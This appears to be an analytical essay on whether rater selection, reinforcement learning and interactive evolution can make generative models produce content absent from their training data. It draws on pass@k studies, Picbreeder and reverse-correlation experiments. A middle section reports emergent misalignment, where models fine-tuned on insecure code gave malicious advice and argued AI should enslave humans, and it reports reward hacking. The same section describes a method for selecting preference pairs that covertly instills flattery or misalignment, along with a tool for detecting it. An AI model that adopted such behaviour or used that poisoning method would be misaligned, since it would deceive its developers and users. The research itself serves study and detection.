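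Wu and colleagues measured how much this matters in reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers. They compared models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, small by current standards, before and after training, and gave each model up to thousands of attempts per question. On hard graph-coloring puzzles, training raised the first-attempt success rate from 12% to 96%, but both versions solved every puzzle when given 2,048 attempts at each. Across six comparisons, questions that only the trained model could solve made up at most 2% of its successes. One trained model solved 48 questions that the original model had not, but failed to solve 175 that the original had.

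This fits the reweighting argument well, but the 48 gains are hard to interpret. After 8,192 failures in a row, we can be 95% confident only that the untrained model's success rate is below about 1 in 2,700. It may have had a small chance of solving those questions, or training may have produced something new.

Raters can do far better than blind search if they can recognize partial progress. If the biology requires three steps and the model gets each one right once in a thousand tries, it gets all three right together once in a billion. Raters who can recognize only the finished answer therefore need about a billion samples to see it. If they can recognize each step on its own, they need about a thousand samples to find the first, and training can then make that step routine. Repeating this for the second and third steps brings the total to about 3,000 samples.

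Raters' ability to bring out rare content depends heavily on whether the model sometimes produces intermediate steps that raters can recognize as improvements. Dog breeders can work toward a dachshund in this way because they can see that a puppy with slightly shorter legs is closer to one. The same approach fails for guessing a stranger's PIN, because if the PIN is 4071, a guess of 4070 is rejected just as 9312 would be.

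### Recognizing an answer and knowing it

Very little information can change a model a great deal when the model already has the underlying knowledge. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter language model on school math problems by rewarding correct answers. They adjusted only 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes (208 bits), and accuracy rose from 76% to 91%. That is far too little information to hold a course in arithmetic, so most of the skill must have been in the model already. They note that models of this family may have seen similar problems in their original training.

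*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) starts from the same puzzle. A single score at the end of a very long answer seems to teach a model almost nothing, yet the training works remarkably well. If it works because scores mostly bring out existing skills, that success may not carry over to a model trained on filtered data, because the developer has tried to remove the knowledge that the scores would bring out.

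Raters can most easily steer a model toward a feature that can be described briefly and that anyone can recognize. To breed the striped creature with six legs, they only need to see that one picture has clearer stripes than another, or an extra leg, which takes no knowledge of zoology. A few dozen bits of information from their votes may be enough.

A long technical text is much harder. Suppose the model would write the correct instructions with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, so singling them out takes 1,000 bits. At about 3 unpredictable bits per token, the text would be about 330 tokens long, less than a page. A four-way choice supplies at most 2 bits, so raters would need to make at least 500 of them. Making the text appear half the time would require about 346 nats, more than three times the upper end of what the Anthropic team typically saw.

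Five hundred choices are few for a service with thousands of raters, but every choice has to be informative, so the raters must already know the right answer or have some way to test it. If they can't tell a correct temperature from a wrong one, their votes only carry information about which version sounds better. A rater with a slight sense of the answer, who picks the right one of two versions 60% of the time, provides only about 0.03 bits per vote, so 1,000 bits would take more than 34,000 votes.

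When testing is easy, it can replace knowledge. Someone who can't write a program can still run two versions and vote for the one that works. Testing a claim about a virus may take a laboratory and several weeks, and the resulting vote still provides at most a bit or two of information.

Raters who know the whole text can more easily type it. GPT-2 chooses each token from 50,257 possibilities, so one token can carry up to 15.6 bits. Even at 3 bits per token, a written correction of 100 tokens carries as much information as 150 perfect four-way choices. Thinking Machines likewise notes that the information in written examples grows with their length, unlike the information in a reward.

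Wu and colleagues trained one model in two ways on the same math problems. Training on written solutions maintained or widened the range of questions the model could solve on all six tests, while reinforcement learning narrowed that range on four of them.

Prompts can bring in knowledge in the same way. If a user's question includes a fact missing from the training data, the model may repeat it in the answer, other users may approve, and training on their votes can make the model more likely to state that fact unprompted. The information comes from the user who wrote the prompt, and the votes help spread it.

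## How models get past their data: variation and generalization

In the reweighting theorem, new candidates come only from the model's current distribution, and training on one output affects the others only by taking probability away from them. Real systems break both assumptions. An evolutionary search alters the surviving candidates before raters vote again. A neural network uses the same weights for all its outputs, so a vote for one output also changes the probability of others that no rater has seen.

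### What variation adds to selection

Suppose raters are selecting pictures for stripes, and each picture has a score for how striped it is. The scores in the first batch follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In each round the raters keep the most striped 20%, and the next batch's scores come from a new bell curve fitted to the scores of the pictures they kept.

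The top 20% of the first batch are the pictures above 0.84, and their mean is 1.40. They vary less than the whole batch did, with a standard deviation of 0.47. In the second round, the mean of the best 20% is therefore 1.40 × 0.47, or about 0.65, higher than in the first. Each increase is 0.47 times the one before, so the mean can never pass 1.40 / (1 − 0.47), which is about 2.6.

Suppose the program also mutates the survivors, adding enough random change to return the standard deviation to 1 before the next vote. Each round then produces the full gain of 1.40.

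| Round | Mean if the spread shrinks | Spread | Mean if mutation restores the spread to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.40 | 0.47 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 2.05 | 0.22 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 2.36 | 0.10 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 2.57 | 0.02 | 7.0 |
| 10 | 2.63 | 0.0005 | 14.0 |

The original bell curve is *e*⁹⁸, or about 10⁴³, times higher at its peak than at 14. Finding one picture above 14 by sampling from that curve would take around 10⁴⁴ pictures. With the breeding loop, at 1,000 pictures per round, it takes 10,000.

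Refitting partly causes the stall at 2.6, because it throws away the far tail of the curve. Exact reweighting with unlimited samples would do better. Ten rounds would leave only the top one in 9.8 million of the original pictures, all above 5.2, which is still far short of 14.

The example favors mutation by assuming that a random change is as likely to add stripes when there are already 13 as when there are none, and that raters can still see the difference. Neither assumption necessarily holds for an image generator, where a heavily mutated input may produce only noise.

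Recombination also adds candidates. Suppose one parent picture has stripes, the other has six legs, and each trait depends on a single input number. If the program takes each number at random from one parent or the other, a quarter of the offspring inherit both traits, even if no earlier picture had both.

### Training on one output changes others

Retraining a model on the outputs that people picked involves no separate mutation step. New combinations can still appear, because the model generalizes.

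Suppose an image model draws a giraffe in one picture out of 1,000 and uses a woodcut style just as often. Its training data has no woodcut giraffes, but the model has learned subject and style independently, so it draws one about once in a million pictures. Raters see four pictures at a time and pick any that has a giraffe or looks like a woodcut. If each new model copied the picks exactly, the share of woodcut giraffes could at most quadruple each round. After four rounds they would make up at most one picture in 3,900, and only if some had appeared in the first round.

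A model that learns subject and style separately starts producing woodcut giraffes much sooner. In each of the early rounds, giraffes and woodcuts each become nearly four times as common, so the combination becomes nearly sixteen times as common. After four rounds, each feature appears in about 20% of the pictures and the combination in about 4%. A few thousand pictures per round would be enough, because the raters don't have to see a woodcut giraffe for the model to start drawing one.

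Real networks don't separate features this neatly, and how far they generalize has to be tested. Much of the evidence comes from reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Since 2025, researchers have disagreed about whether such training gives a language model new abilities or only sharpens the ones it has, making it produce correct answers more often when it could already produce them.

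### The evidence for sharpening

Both sides mostly measure pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. If training only sharpens, the original model should catch up with the trained one given enough attempts.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions trained with reinforcement learning, using mathematics, programming and problems that include pictures. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models caught up and then overtook them as the number of attempts grew. With 128 attempts on a math test called Minerva, the original 32-billion-parameter model led by about 9 points. In a separate run, training raised the share of training problems solved in one attempt from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share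 solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

A model given hundreds of attempts may guess the right number. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable questions in one test, and they found at least one sound solution for 24 of the original model's 25 questions. They also report that the original model gave high probability to the trained model's solutions, which would mean it could already produce them before the training. That check covered only two problems, so it is much weaker evidence than the pass@k curves. Training on solutions written by a stronger model, by contrast, raised the whole curve.

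Wu and colleagues found the same reversal on some tasks with far more attempts. On a puzzle about counting animals' legs, training raised first-attempt success from 4% to 28%, but after 1,024 attempts the original model had solved 40% of the puzzles and the trained model 30%. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, the original model reached 93.3% after 8,192 attempts and the trained model 83.3%, a difference of three problems.

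The trained model in those two comparisons came from ProRL, a 2025 method for unusually long training runs. ProRL periodically replaces the reference model with a newer one, which resets the KL penalty and lets the model keep changing. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) reports ProRL's claim that prolonged training can make problems solvable that the original model fails even under extensive sampling.

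Wu and colleagues' own data partly support this, even though losses outnumbered gains. Of the 48 questions that a later ProRL model gained, 39 were outside mathematics. The earlier model kept its lead on three kinds of puzzle even at the largest number of attempts tested.

### The evidence for new abilities

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, object that most tests use problems the original model can already solve, so reinforcement learning puts little pressure on the model to find anything new. They built a task the model could not have seen in pretraining, using 25 functions that change a string of letters, for example by removing the vowels or repeating every character. Each function has a meaningless name such as func_16.

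Yuan and colleagues first taught an 8-billion-parameter Llama model what each function does on its own. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on problems that apply one function to the result of another, rewarding only the correct final string. They tested it on functions left out of this second stage. Accuracy rose from about 5% to 30% on three-function problems and from 1% to 15% on four-function problems, although the reinforcement learning had never combined more than two functions. On five-function problems, the trained model's lead grew from 4 points with one attempt per problem to about 25 points with 1,024, the opposite of what Yue and colleagues saw.

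The skill also carried over to Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Training on the string problems alone raised accuracy on three-number puzzles from about 17% to 35% in a model that had already learned the basic Countdown skills, but a model without those skills failed completely. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, trained models directly on Countdown and also found that they solved puzzles whose solutions had a structure not seen in training, though some structures remained difficult.

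A skeptic can answer that even 1,024 failures don't prove that an ability was missing, and that nobody knows everything a Llama model was trained on. To address the second point, Abdulsalam and colleagues trained a small network from scratch on data they generated themselves. The data were chains of symbol replacements that followed rules such as "ae becomes c" and "bc becomes a". The network then had to reduce a long string to a single symbol within 256 tokens, and it was rewarded only for the right final symbol. On the harder problems, applying one rule at a time takes more than 256 tokens.

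The original network failed all 1,024 attempts at each of the 32 hardest test problems. After reinforcement learning, it could reliably solve problems of this difficulty within 16 attempts. It did so with shortcuts, such as turning "bae" straight into "a", which is valid because "ae" becomes "c" and "bc" then becomes "a". The pretraining data contained no such shortcuts. They became common only after thousands of training steps, and the network reused them on later problems.

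This is good evidence that scoring finished answers can lead a model to produce content absent from its training data. But the shortcuts were combinations absent from the data, and anyone who knew the rules could have worked them out. Abdulsalam and colleagues found a similar effect when they trained a pretrained 4-billion-parameter model to simplify logic circuits.

### Why picking winners does worse

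Both experiments also included a method that closely resembles curation. In rejection fine-tuning, the model writes answers, a program discards the wrong ones, and the model learns to imitate the rest. In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, this method never got above 2.6% on three-function problems. In Abdulsalam and colleagues' experiment, it improved faster than reinforcement learning at first and then leveled off.

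Abdulsalam and colleagues attribute the difference to how each method treats failures. A chain of steps can reach the right symbol despite an invalid step, and imitation copies that step along with the valid ones. Their reinforcement learning method compares several attempts at the same problem and makes a step less likely if it appears more often in failures than in successes. Rejected attempts therefore carry useful information. A company that trains only on the picture each user enlarged discards this information, while one that trains on comparisons or thumbs-down clicks keeps some of it.

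### When composition fails

*OMEGA* (2025), by contrast, found that models that had mastered two mathematical skills separately through reinforcement learning usually failed when a problem needed both. Yuan and colleagues reply that this training never rewarded combining skills, and their own model's accuracy on three-function problems also stayed near zero when they trained it on single functions. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) likewise found, on tasks with data structures, that training on separate skills did not teach models to combine them.

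*Select and Improve* (2026) is harder to reconcile with Yuan and colleagues. Its reinforcement learning did reward combining skills, using problems with three to five parts. This helped a great deal if the model had already been trained on written two-part examples, but not at all if it had only the separate skills. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) reports a similar result for strings and four functions. Reinforcement learning alone stayed below 3% accuracy, while training first on composed examples raised accuracy to about 40%, and subsequent reinforcement learning raised it to about 50%.

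*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) offers an explanation that fits most of these results. Models that could reliably carry out every step still failed to improve if they never produced a complete solution during training. Adding a modest number of composed examples, enough for the models to produce complete solutions occasionally, led to large gains. The model that Yuan and colleagues trained could already solve two-function problems given enough attempts, so its training had successes to start from.

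Improving individual steps can also make complete solutions appear. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that the chance of finishing a chain of steps falls exponentially with its length. If a model gets each of ten steps right half the time, it completes the chain about once in 1,024 attempts. At 90% per step, it succeeds about 35% of the time. Training that only sharpens each step can therefore let a model regularly produce solutions it almost never reached before, which makes it harder to distinguish sharpening from new ability.

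### Gains that the averages hide

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, explain how a model can learn to solve new problems while its pass@256 falls. Training usually gives the model about eight attempts at each problem. If one of the eight succeeds, 256 attempts would almost certainly include a success, so more training on that problem can hardly raise its pass@256. But it can make the model's answers less varied, which hurts performance on other problems. In their main run, training from the 5th to the 20th pass through the data raised pass@1 on two hard tests from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 dropped from 75.2% to 70.6%.

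They also tracked the problems that the original model had failed in all 256 attempts. Early in training, the model began to solve some of these, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number of other problems. A few of the gains may be luck, but when Chen and colleagues trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the original model's on difficult tests. Every answer in that training was wrong and received a negative score, so a model can expand the range of problems it solves through negative scores alone.

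A model can't learn from such problems in the usual form of this training, which scores each attempt against the average of its group. If all attempts fail, each one equals the average and its relative score is zero. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, addressed this by showing the model a teacher's solutions to 20 hard problems at the start of each of three rounds. Average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points across five models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. A few dozen written solutions are little data, but they come from outside the model, so this result is better evidence about written answers than about votes.

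Newer work has not settled the dispute. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that training changes the model's final outputs but not its internal representations of arithmetic errors. Still, Abdulsalam and colleagues' experiment is hard to explain as sharpening alone, because they knew exactly what the pretraining data contained. The most likely interpretation is that selection can build new combinations from parts the model already has, provided the model sometimes succeeds, or at least makes some attempts that are better than others. Nearly all of this evidence comes from experiments with small models and with grading programs that never misjudge a final answer. Human raters are less consistent, but unlike a program that checks only the final answer, they can reward partial progress.

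### A proof nobody had written

In November 2026, a research system running an unreleased Anthropic model proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about the limits of quantum computers. Scott Aaronson reported that month in "Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!" that the proof checker Lean had certified the proof and human experts had gone through it. No proof existed before, so this one can't have been in the training data.

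It is clearly new content, though it presumably follows from mathematics the model had learned. The example doesn't show how much selection contributed, because the model's pretraining, its later training and the system's own search all affected the result.

### Narrow training, broad behavior

Generalization can also produce behavior that a model's trainers never intended. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write computer code with security holes without telling the user about them. The model then gave malicious advice, acted deceptively and argued that AI should enslave humans, all on subjects unrelated to code. The researchers called this effect emergent misalignment.

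Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) analyze the effect further in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. According to Nature Asia's 2026 summary, the fine-tuned GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time and gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a chosen set of unrelated questions, while the original GPT-4o gave none.

The training data was about 6,000 pieces of code and contained no opinions about humanity. A control experiment suggests the apparent intention behind the code mattered more than the code itself. When the researchers presented the same kind of insecure code as material for a security course, the broad misbehavior largely disappeared.

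The behavior was absent from the fine-tuning data, but probably not from what the model had learned earlier. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identifies a pattern of internal activity that exists before fine-tuning and works like a bad character the model can adopt. Blocking this pattern during fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Adding it to a model that had never seen the insecure code produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) likewise found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning partly predicts how misaligned its answers will be afterward.

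So training on insecure code seems to have brought out something the model had already learned in pretraining. Emergent misalignment is therefore strong evidence that training on one kind of output can change very different behavior, but poor evidence that a model can acquire information it never had.

In these experiments the model learned by imitating examples, not from ratings. Reward hacking, in which a model finds an unintended way to get a high score, is closer to learning from raters. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) lists reward hacks among the kinds of training data that reproduce the effect, citing Anthropic's November 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues among other evidence. In the paper's own experiments, fine-tuning a model on harmless-looking data to take one narrow political stance, which a developer might do on purpose, shifted it toward a whole ideology.

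### Hidden effects of selected votes

A dataset can change a model's behavior even when nobody can see the cause in any single example. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026), researchers made GPT-4.1 misaligned by training it on insecure code, then had it write sequences of numbers. They removed sequences containing numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Another model trained on the remaining sequences could still become misaligned. Researchers call this subliminal learning.

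In that experiment, a misaligned model wrote the data. *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (2026) describes a method that needs no new data, only a choice of which existing votes to train on. According to slides from a Stanford seminar (2026), the goal is for a model trained on the chosen subset to behave as if it had a particular system prompt, a standing instruction that a developer places before every conversation.

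The method uses a second model, the teacher, to score each pair of answers in a preference dataset:

w = [ln p(chosen | x, s) − ln p(rejected | x, s)] − [ln p(chosen | x) − ln p(rejected | x)]

Here x is the user's prompt, s is the system prompt, and p is the teacher's probability of writing the answer. The first bracket measures how strongly the teacher favors the rater's chosen answer with the system prompt, and the second measures this without it. If the teacher favors the chosen answer by 3 with the system prompt and by 1 without it, the pair scores 2. The method keeps pairs with high scores.

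Each pair pushes the model only slightly toward the behavior that the system prompt describes, but the pushes all go in the same direction, so they add up over thousands of pairs. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that training on the selected pairs with DPO brings out the behavior, even though the pairs look unrelated to the system prompt. Unlike the effect with numbers, this one also carries over to models of a different kind from the teacher.

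That study used a 1-billion-parameter teacher to choose 25,000 of 740,000 pairs, about 3.4%, and the chosen pairs could transmit either flattery or misalignment. Its researchers also built a tool that searches for a written prompt matching a dataset's hidden effect. When run on the chosen pairs, the tool recovered prompts that described the trait. A developer who suspects tampering could use such a tool to look for it, since reading the pairs one by one would probably reveal little.

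All the raters behind such a subset may have voted honestly, but whoever decides which votes count also has influence, potentially a lot. Choosing 25,000 items out of 740,000 can carry up to about 158,000 bits of information beyond what the votes contain. However, the scores depend on how the teacher reacts to the system prompt, so the method works for behavior that a short instruction can already bring out in the teacher, such as flattery. If the teacher has never learned a fact about a virus, a prompt can't make it favor the answer that states the fact correctly unless the prompt supplies the fact.

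## What interactive evolution studies found

In interactive evolution, people choose among pictures and nobody retrains a model afterward. An unexpected picture must therefore come from some combination of the generator, random variation and people's choices. Most of these experiments are older and simpler than the ones on language models, but they make it easier to tell which of the three was responsible.

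### Pictures from networks that learned nothing

Picbreeder, the image-breeding website, is an extreme case because the small networks that draw its pictures have no training data. A network computes the color of each point from its position and its distance from the center, using a few standard functions. Sine and cosine make patterns repeat, and the bell-shaped Gaussian function makes them symmetrical. Mutation changes the network's connections and sometimes adds new parts, so the images can become more complex over time. The user sees 15 images, picks one or more as parents, and gets a new set of 15.

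*Picbreeder* (Secretan, Beato and colleagues, 2011) reports that the site collected more than 7,500 published images in its first three years, including faces, animals, landscapes and planets. The system had no training data from which these categories could have come. But its designers had built in a tendency toward symmetry and repetition, which are features of faces and animals.

Secretan and colleagues tested what that tendency produces without people by running the same kind of evolution for similar numbers of generations with randomly picked parents. The images had some structure but didn't look like anything familiar. The comparison is informal, because the paper prints only a small sample of each kind and the bred images were chosen as a showcase. Still, the people's choices probably account for much of the difference.

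Users' choices carried surprisingly little information. Picking one image out of 15 conveys at most 3.9 bits. The average published image had about 151 generations behind it, so the choices that led to it total at most about 590 bits, roughly one line of plain text (more if users often picked several parents at once). That was enough to produce a recognizable face, which fits the earlier argument that raters steer most easily toward things anyone can recognize.

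Few people would sit through 151 generations. Secretan and colleagues cite a usual limit of 10 to 20 before a user tires, and sessions on Picbreeder averaged about 20. Images went through more generations than that because users built on each other's work. About 88% of the images started from an already published image, and the average image had nearly ten earlier sessions in its ancestry. Of the 763 images in the site's top-rated category, 98% had more than 20 generations behind them, so one person starting from scratch would probably not have reached them.

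### Stepping stones

Kenneth Stanley, one of Picbreeder's creators, bred one of its best-known images, a car, by accident. As he recounts in *The Picbreeder Experiment*, he started from an alien face that another user had bred, because he wanted more alien faces. In some offspring, the eyes had moved down and begun to look like wheels. According to Quanta Magazine (2019), he went along with the change and ended up with a sports car. He points out that he would never have picked the alien face if he had been looking for a car. In an interview with the University of Central Florida (UCF, 2015), he described a butterfly image whose ancestors were bred by many people who had not been thinking about butterflies.

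Stanley calls an image like the alien face a stepping stone, an intermediate result that leads to a later discovery. On Picbreeder, stepping stones seldom resembled what they led to.

Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, tested whether a search aimed at such images could reach them. They chose six Picbreeder images as targets and ran the site's breeding software with a program in place of the user. The program favored the candidates that most closely matched the target in the brightness of each pixel and the change in brightness between neighboring pixels. Each target got 20 runs of up to 30,000 generations, with 150 images per generation instead of 15.

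| Target | Generations users had needed | Successful automated runs |
|---|---|---|
| Simple pattern | 1 | 14 of 20 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 of 20 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 of 20 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 of 20 |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 of 20 |
| Skull | 74 | 0 of 20 |

A run that used all its generations went through 4.5 million images, while the people who bred the skull had seen about 1,100. Even the successful runs on the two easiest targets produced networks two to four times as large as the originals. Woolley and Stanley attribute the extra size to assembling the picture from many small corrections.

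The scoring formula worked when the task was easy. Given the right network structure for the simple pattern, with only the connection strengths left to adjust, the program succeeded in 19 of 20 runs. Woolley and Stanley argue that it failed on the skull because the skull's ancestors didn't resemble one. They looked like a crescent, a donut and a dish, so a program that rewards resemblance to a skull discards them. A more accurate measure of resemblance would make the program even more likely to discard them.

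This doesn't show that people are better than programs at finding skulls, because nobody had asked Picbreeder's users for one. Users evolved thousands of images in different directions, and Woolley and Stanley picked their targets from those images. They say that a person would also find it virtually impossible to breed the skull again from scratch, and that users who arrive with a fixed goal often find the site frustrating.

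Not every automatic method failed. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* cites later work in which a search that also rewarded diversity did better. Gradient descent worked well once the network's structure was fixed, but it calculates how to change each number in the network to bring the picture closer to the target, which raters can't do.

In the dachshund example, the puppy that looks most like the goal is also the best parent for the next litter. In the example of the alien face and the car, the image that looks most like the goal is not the best parent. Picbreeder is therefore good evidence that choosers can produce something that was absent, but much weaker evidence that they can produce a specific thing chosen in advance. The worry in the filtered biology model example is mostly about producing a specific thing.

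Stepping stones also matter for systems that keep only what people like best. Secretan and colleagues found that top-rated images had an average of 0.37 top-rated children each, compared with 0.09 for all images, so popularity was a useful guide. Yet most top-rated images came from parents that were not top-rated, so a site that kept only top-rated images, as strict curation does, would have deleted the parents of most of them.

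### Aiming with a trained generator

A trained generator is easier to steer toward a target because most inputs give a plausible picture of the right kind of object. Bontrager and colleagues asked 16 volunteers to try this with their shoe and face generators. In the first task, each volunteer picked a shoe from a list of generated images, then tried to evolve the same shoe from a random start. In the second, each chose a photograph of a face, either a public-domain picture or their own, and tried to reproduce it. Bontrager and colleagues asked for at least 10 generations per task, and the volunteers averaged 12.7.

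The volunteers rated their success at 3.8 out of 5 for shoes and 2.2 for faces. Many said they had found their shoe within a few generations, but the faces took longer. The volunteers later chose their favorites from a shuffled collection of everything they had selected. On average, the favorite face had appeared 79% of the way through the session and the favorite shoe 56%, so the faces were probably still improving when most people stopped.

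The gap between shoes and faces is not a reliable measure of how hard absent content is to reach. The shoe was the generator's own output, so some input could produce it. The face was a photograph, and the generator may have been unable to produce it from any ordinary input, as Asperti and Tonelli later found for many real faces. People also notice small differences between faces that they would overlook in shoes. The study does not report whether any of the chosen photographs were in the training data.

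Both tasks involved specific items from categories that the training data covered well, and no one tried to breed something outside those categories, such as a chair from the face generator. The unusual inputs that breeding produced seem to have led to visual flaws rather than new kinds of object.

The volunteers' strategies are more informative than their scores. Over half collected traits. They kept one image for its hair and another for the shape of its face, even if neither looked much like the target, and waited for the program to combine them. About a quarter picked the closest overall likeness each time, much as Woolley and Stanley's program had done. Collecting traits gets around the stepping-stone problem when a target has visible parts, because a person can recognize the right hair on the wrong face. Bontrager and colleagues did not measure which strategy worked better, so the advantage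 of collecting traits is still a guess.

### A letter in the noise

Choosers can also supply the content themselves. In *Superstitious Perceptions Reveal Properties of Internal Representations*, Gosselin and Schyns (2003) showed people images of white noise, which is made of random pixels. The observers firmly believed they saw the letter S in the noise and, in a second experiment, a smile on a face, though the noise contained neither. The researchers then combined the images according to the observers' answers, a method called reverse correlation, and obtained a picture of what the observers had in memory.

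*Learning visual biases from human imagination* (2014) explains the usual version of the method, which assumes that the observer compares each noise image with a mental template. By chance, some images match the template slightly better than others, and the observer says yes to those more often. Adding up the chosen images cancels out most of the randomness and leaves what they have in common.

A simple calculation shows why so many images are needed. Suppose the observer's S covers 100 pixels, and pixel values vary randomly around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The observer says yes to an image whenever the pixels along the S add up to more than zero. Each pixel of the S has an expected value of about 0.08 in the average of the chosen images, while the other pixels have an expected value of 0. The random error in each pixel of that average is 1/√n for n chosen images. After 100 images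 the error is 0.1, which hides the S. After 10,000 it is 0.01, and the S stands out, although no single image shows it.

Later experiments have varied a good deal in size. In *Internal surface representations approximated by reverse correlation* (Gosselin, Bacon and Mamassian, 2004), two observers looked for a large plus sign in 20,000 stereograms, pairs of dot patterns that can create an impression of depth. None of the stereograms contained a plus sign. Goffaux, Jacques and colleagues asked 16 observers to look for a face in 400 noise images while recording their brain activity.

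The S was absent in the strongest of the four senses, since nobody could work it out from random pixels. All the information about its shape came from the observers' answers. So people can add absent information to a picture through their choices alone, provided they already have it.

This was not interactive evolution, however, because nobody bred new images from the chosen ones. The researchers got a clear S by averaging, which combined traces spread over many images. Exact reweighting would only have made the slightly S-like noise images more common, without producing a clear S. A network trained on the chosen images might do something similar to averaging, since it also learns what its examples share, but the experiment did not test that.

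### Pooling the votes

Averaging works when all the choosers have the same thing in mind, but otherwise their preferences can cancel out. Secretan and colleagues describe an earlier website, the Living Image Project, which bred pictures with networks like Picbreeder's but pooled everyone's votes. Visitors could cast up to 25 votes a day, and the site moved to the next generation after 300 votes. In 14 months it collected 8,346 votes and completed 25 generations, about as many as one Picbreeder user completes in a session or two. The voters had no way to agree on a direction, which made it hard to reach anything recognizable. On Picbreeder, users who disagree can start separate branches.

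Hall and Yaman pooled ratings from five people to evolve images from a generator trained on 81,444 artworks in 27 styles. Training also discouraged the generator from making pictures in any one recognizable style. Selection only weakly favored images with higher average ratings, since an image that averaged 7 was 1.4 times as likely to become a parent as one that averaged 5. For comparison, they repeated the process from the same starting images using a program that scores pictures for beauty.

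Thirty-one other people then compared pairs of images, one bred and one random. They preferred the images bred from human ratings 60% of the time and those bred from the program's scores 49% of the time, which is no better than chance. Strangers therefore shared the five raters' taste, at least modestly. But the result comes from a single run with human raters, and the ten test images were among the best of that run.

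When two images became too similar, the software replaced one with a fresh random image. Fourteen of the 17 replacements scored above the average of their generation. Hall and Yaman suggest that the raters may have welcomed novelty. Another possible explanation is that the bred images were not much better than random ones, although the average score rose through the run.

Nobody compared the results with the 81,444 artworks, so the study provides little evidence about absent content. It does illustrate how averaging scores can work against unusual images. The raters sometimes disagreed completely, and one image received scores from 1 to 10. If one person gives an image 10 and the other four give it 3, it averages 4.4 and will probably leave fewer offspring than most. On Picbreeder, the person who gave it 10 could have started a new branch from it.

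### Larger and more varied groups

If stepping stones survive because a rater happens to like them, a more varied group of raters should find more of them. The evidence for this is suggestive but weaker than one might expect.

Picbreeder had over 500 registered users, but the ten most active published more than half of the top-rated images, and one person published over 2,500 images. The variety on the site evidently didn't require equal participation.

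Artbreeder offers a much larger sample. The site now uses the diffusion models Stable Diffusion and FLUX, and it holds daily events called remix parties. Each event starts from one image, which users combine with other images and, optionally, text prompts. They can then remix each other's results. In *Dynamics of collective creativity in AI art competitions*, Youngblood, Nusz and Simon (2026) analyzed 130,882 images from 368 of these events. They trained a program on half of the events and used it to estimate how unusual each image in the other half was. This measures novelty relative to other Artbreeder images, so a novel image can still resemble thousands of pictures in the diffusion models' training data.

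On Artbreeder, larger events produced only slightly more novel images. When the number of participants rose by one standard deviation, novelty rose by 0.022 standard deviations and complexity fell by 0.045. An unusual text prompt had a far larger effect on novelty (0.253), because prompts let users add content directly.

Youngblood and colleagues also report that the images drifted toward common themes, such as steampunk scenes and alien architecture. They write that images become less novel and less complex the longer an event runs and the more remixes separate them from the starting image, but their table of estimates only partly supports this. Novelty and complexity do decline slightly over time, but the number of remixes has no clear effect on novelty (−0.003, with an interval that includes zero) and slightly increases complexity (+0.009). They identified the themes by looking over a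 map of the images, so the drift is plausible but not well measured.

One possible cause is that users were slightly less likely to remix more novel images, even though those images got slightly more likes. On a site like this, only remixes produce offspring. Youngblood and colleagues urge caution because their model explains only 9% of the variation in how often people remixed an image.

### When the raters are AI models

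Researchers can vary the personalities of AI raters, which is hard to do with a human crowd. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* describes an experiment in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro replaced the users of a rebuilt Picbreeder. In each session the model chose a starting point, bred images for 20 generations, and published one. Separate copies of the model rated the published images from 1 to 5. Each version of the experiment ran for 2,000 sessions and was repeated six times.

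The main measure of variety, visual coverage, uses a network that places similar images close together in an abstract space. A program picks 100 images that are as far apart as possible, then finds how large the spheres around them must be to cover the whole collection. A more varied collection needs larger spheres.

| Who chose | Visual coverage | Closeness to common objects |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.612 | 0.080 |
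| Gemini, default | 0.614 | 0.087 |
| Gemini, 10 personalities | 0.605 | 0.086 |
| Gemini, 100 personalities | 0.659 | 0.089 |
| Gemini, 1,000 personalities | 0.665 | 0.088 |
| Picbreeder's human users | 0.681 | 0.089 |

The personalities were short descriptions placed before the same model's instructions, so they were not equivalent to 1,000 different raters. Ten of them didn't help. Each kept returning to its own part of the collection, and one that was looking for the dry red of terracotta clay published many nearly identical red swatches.

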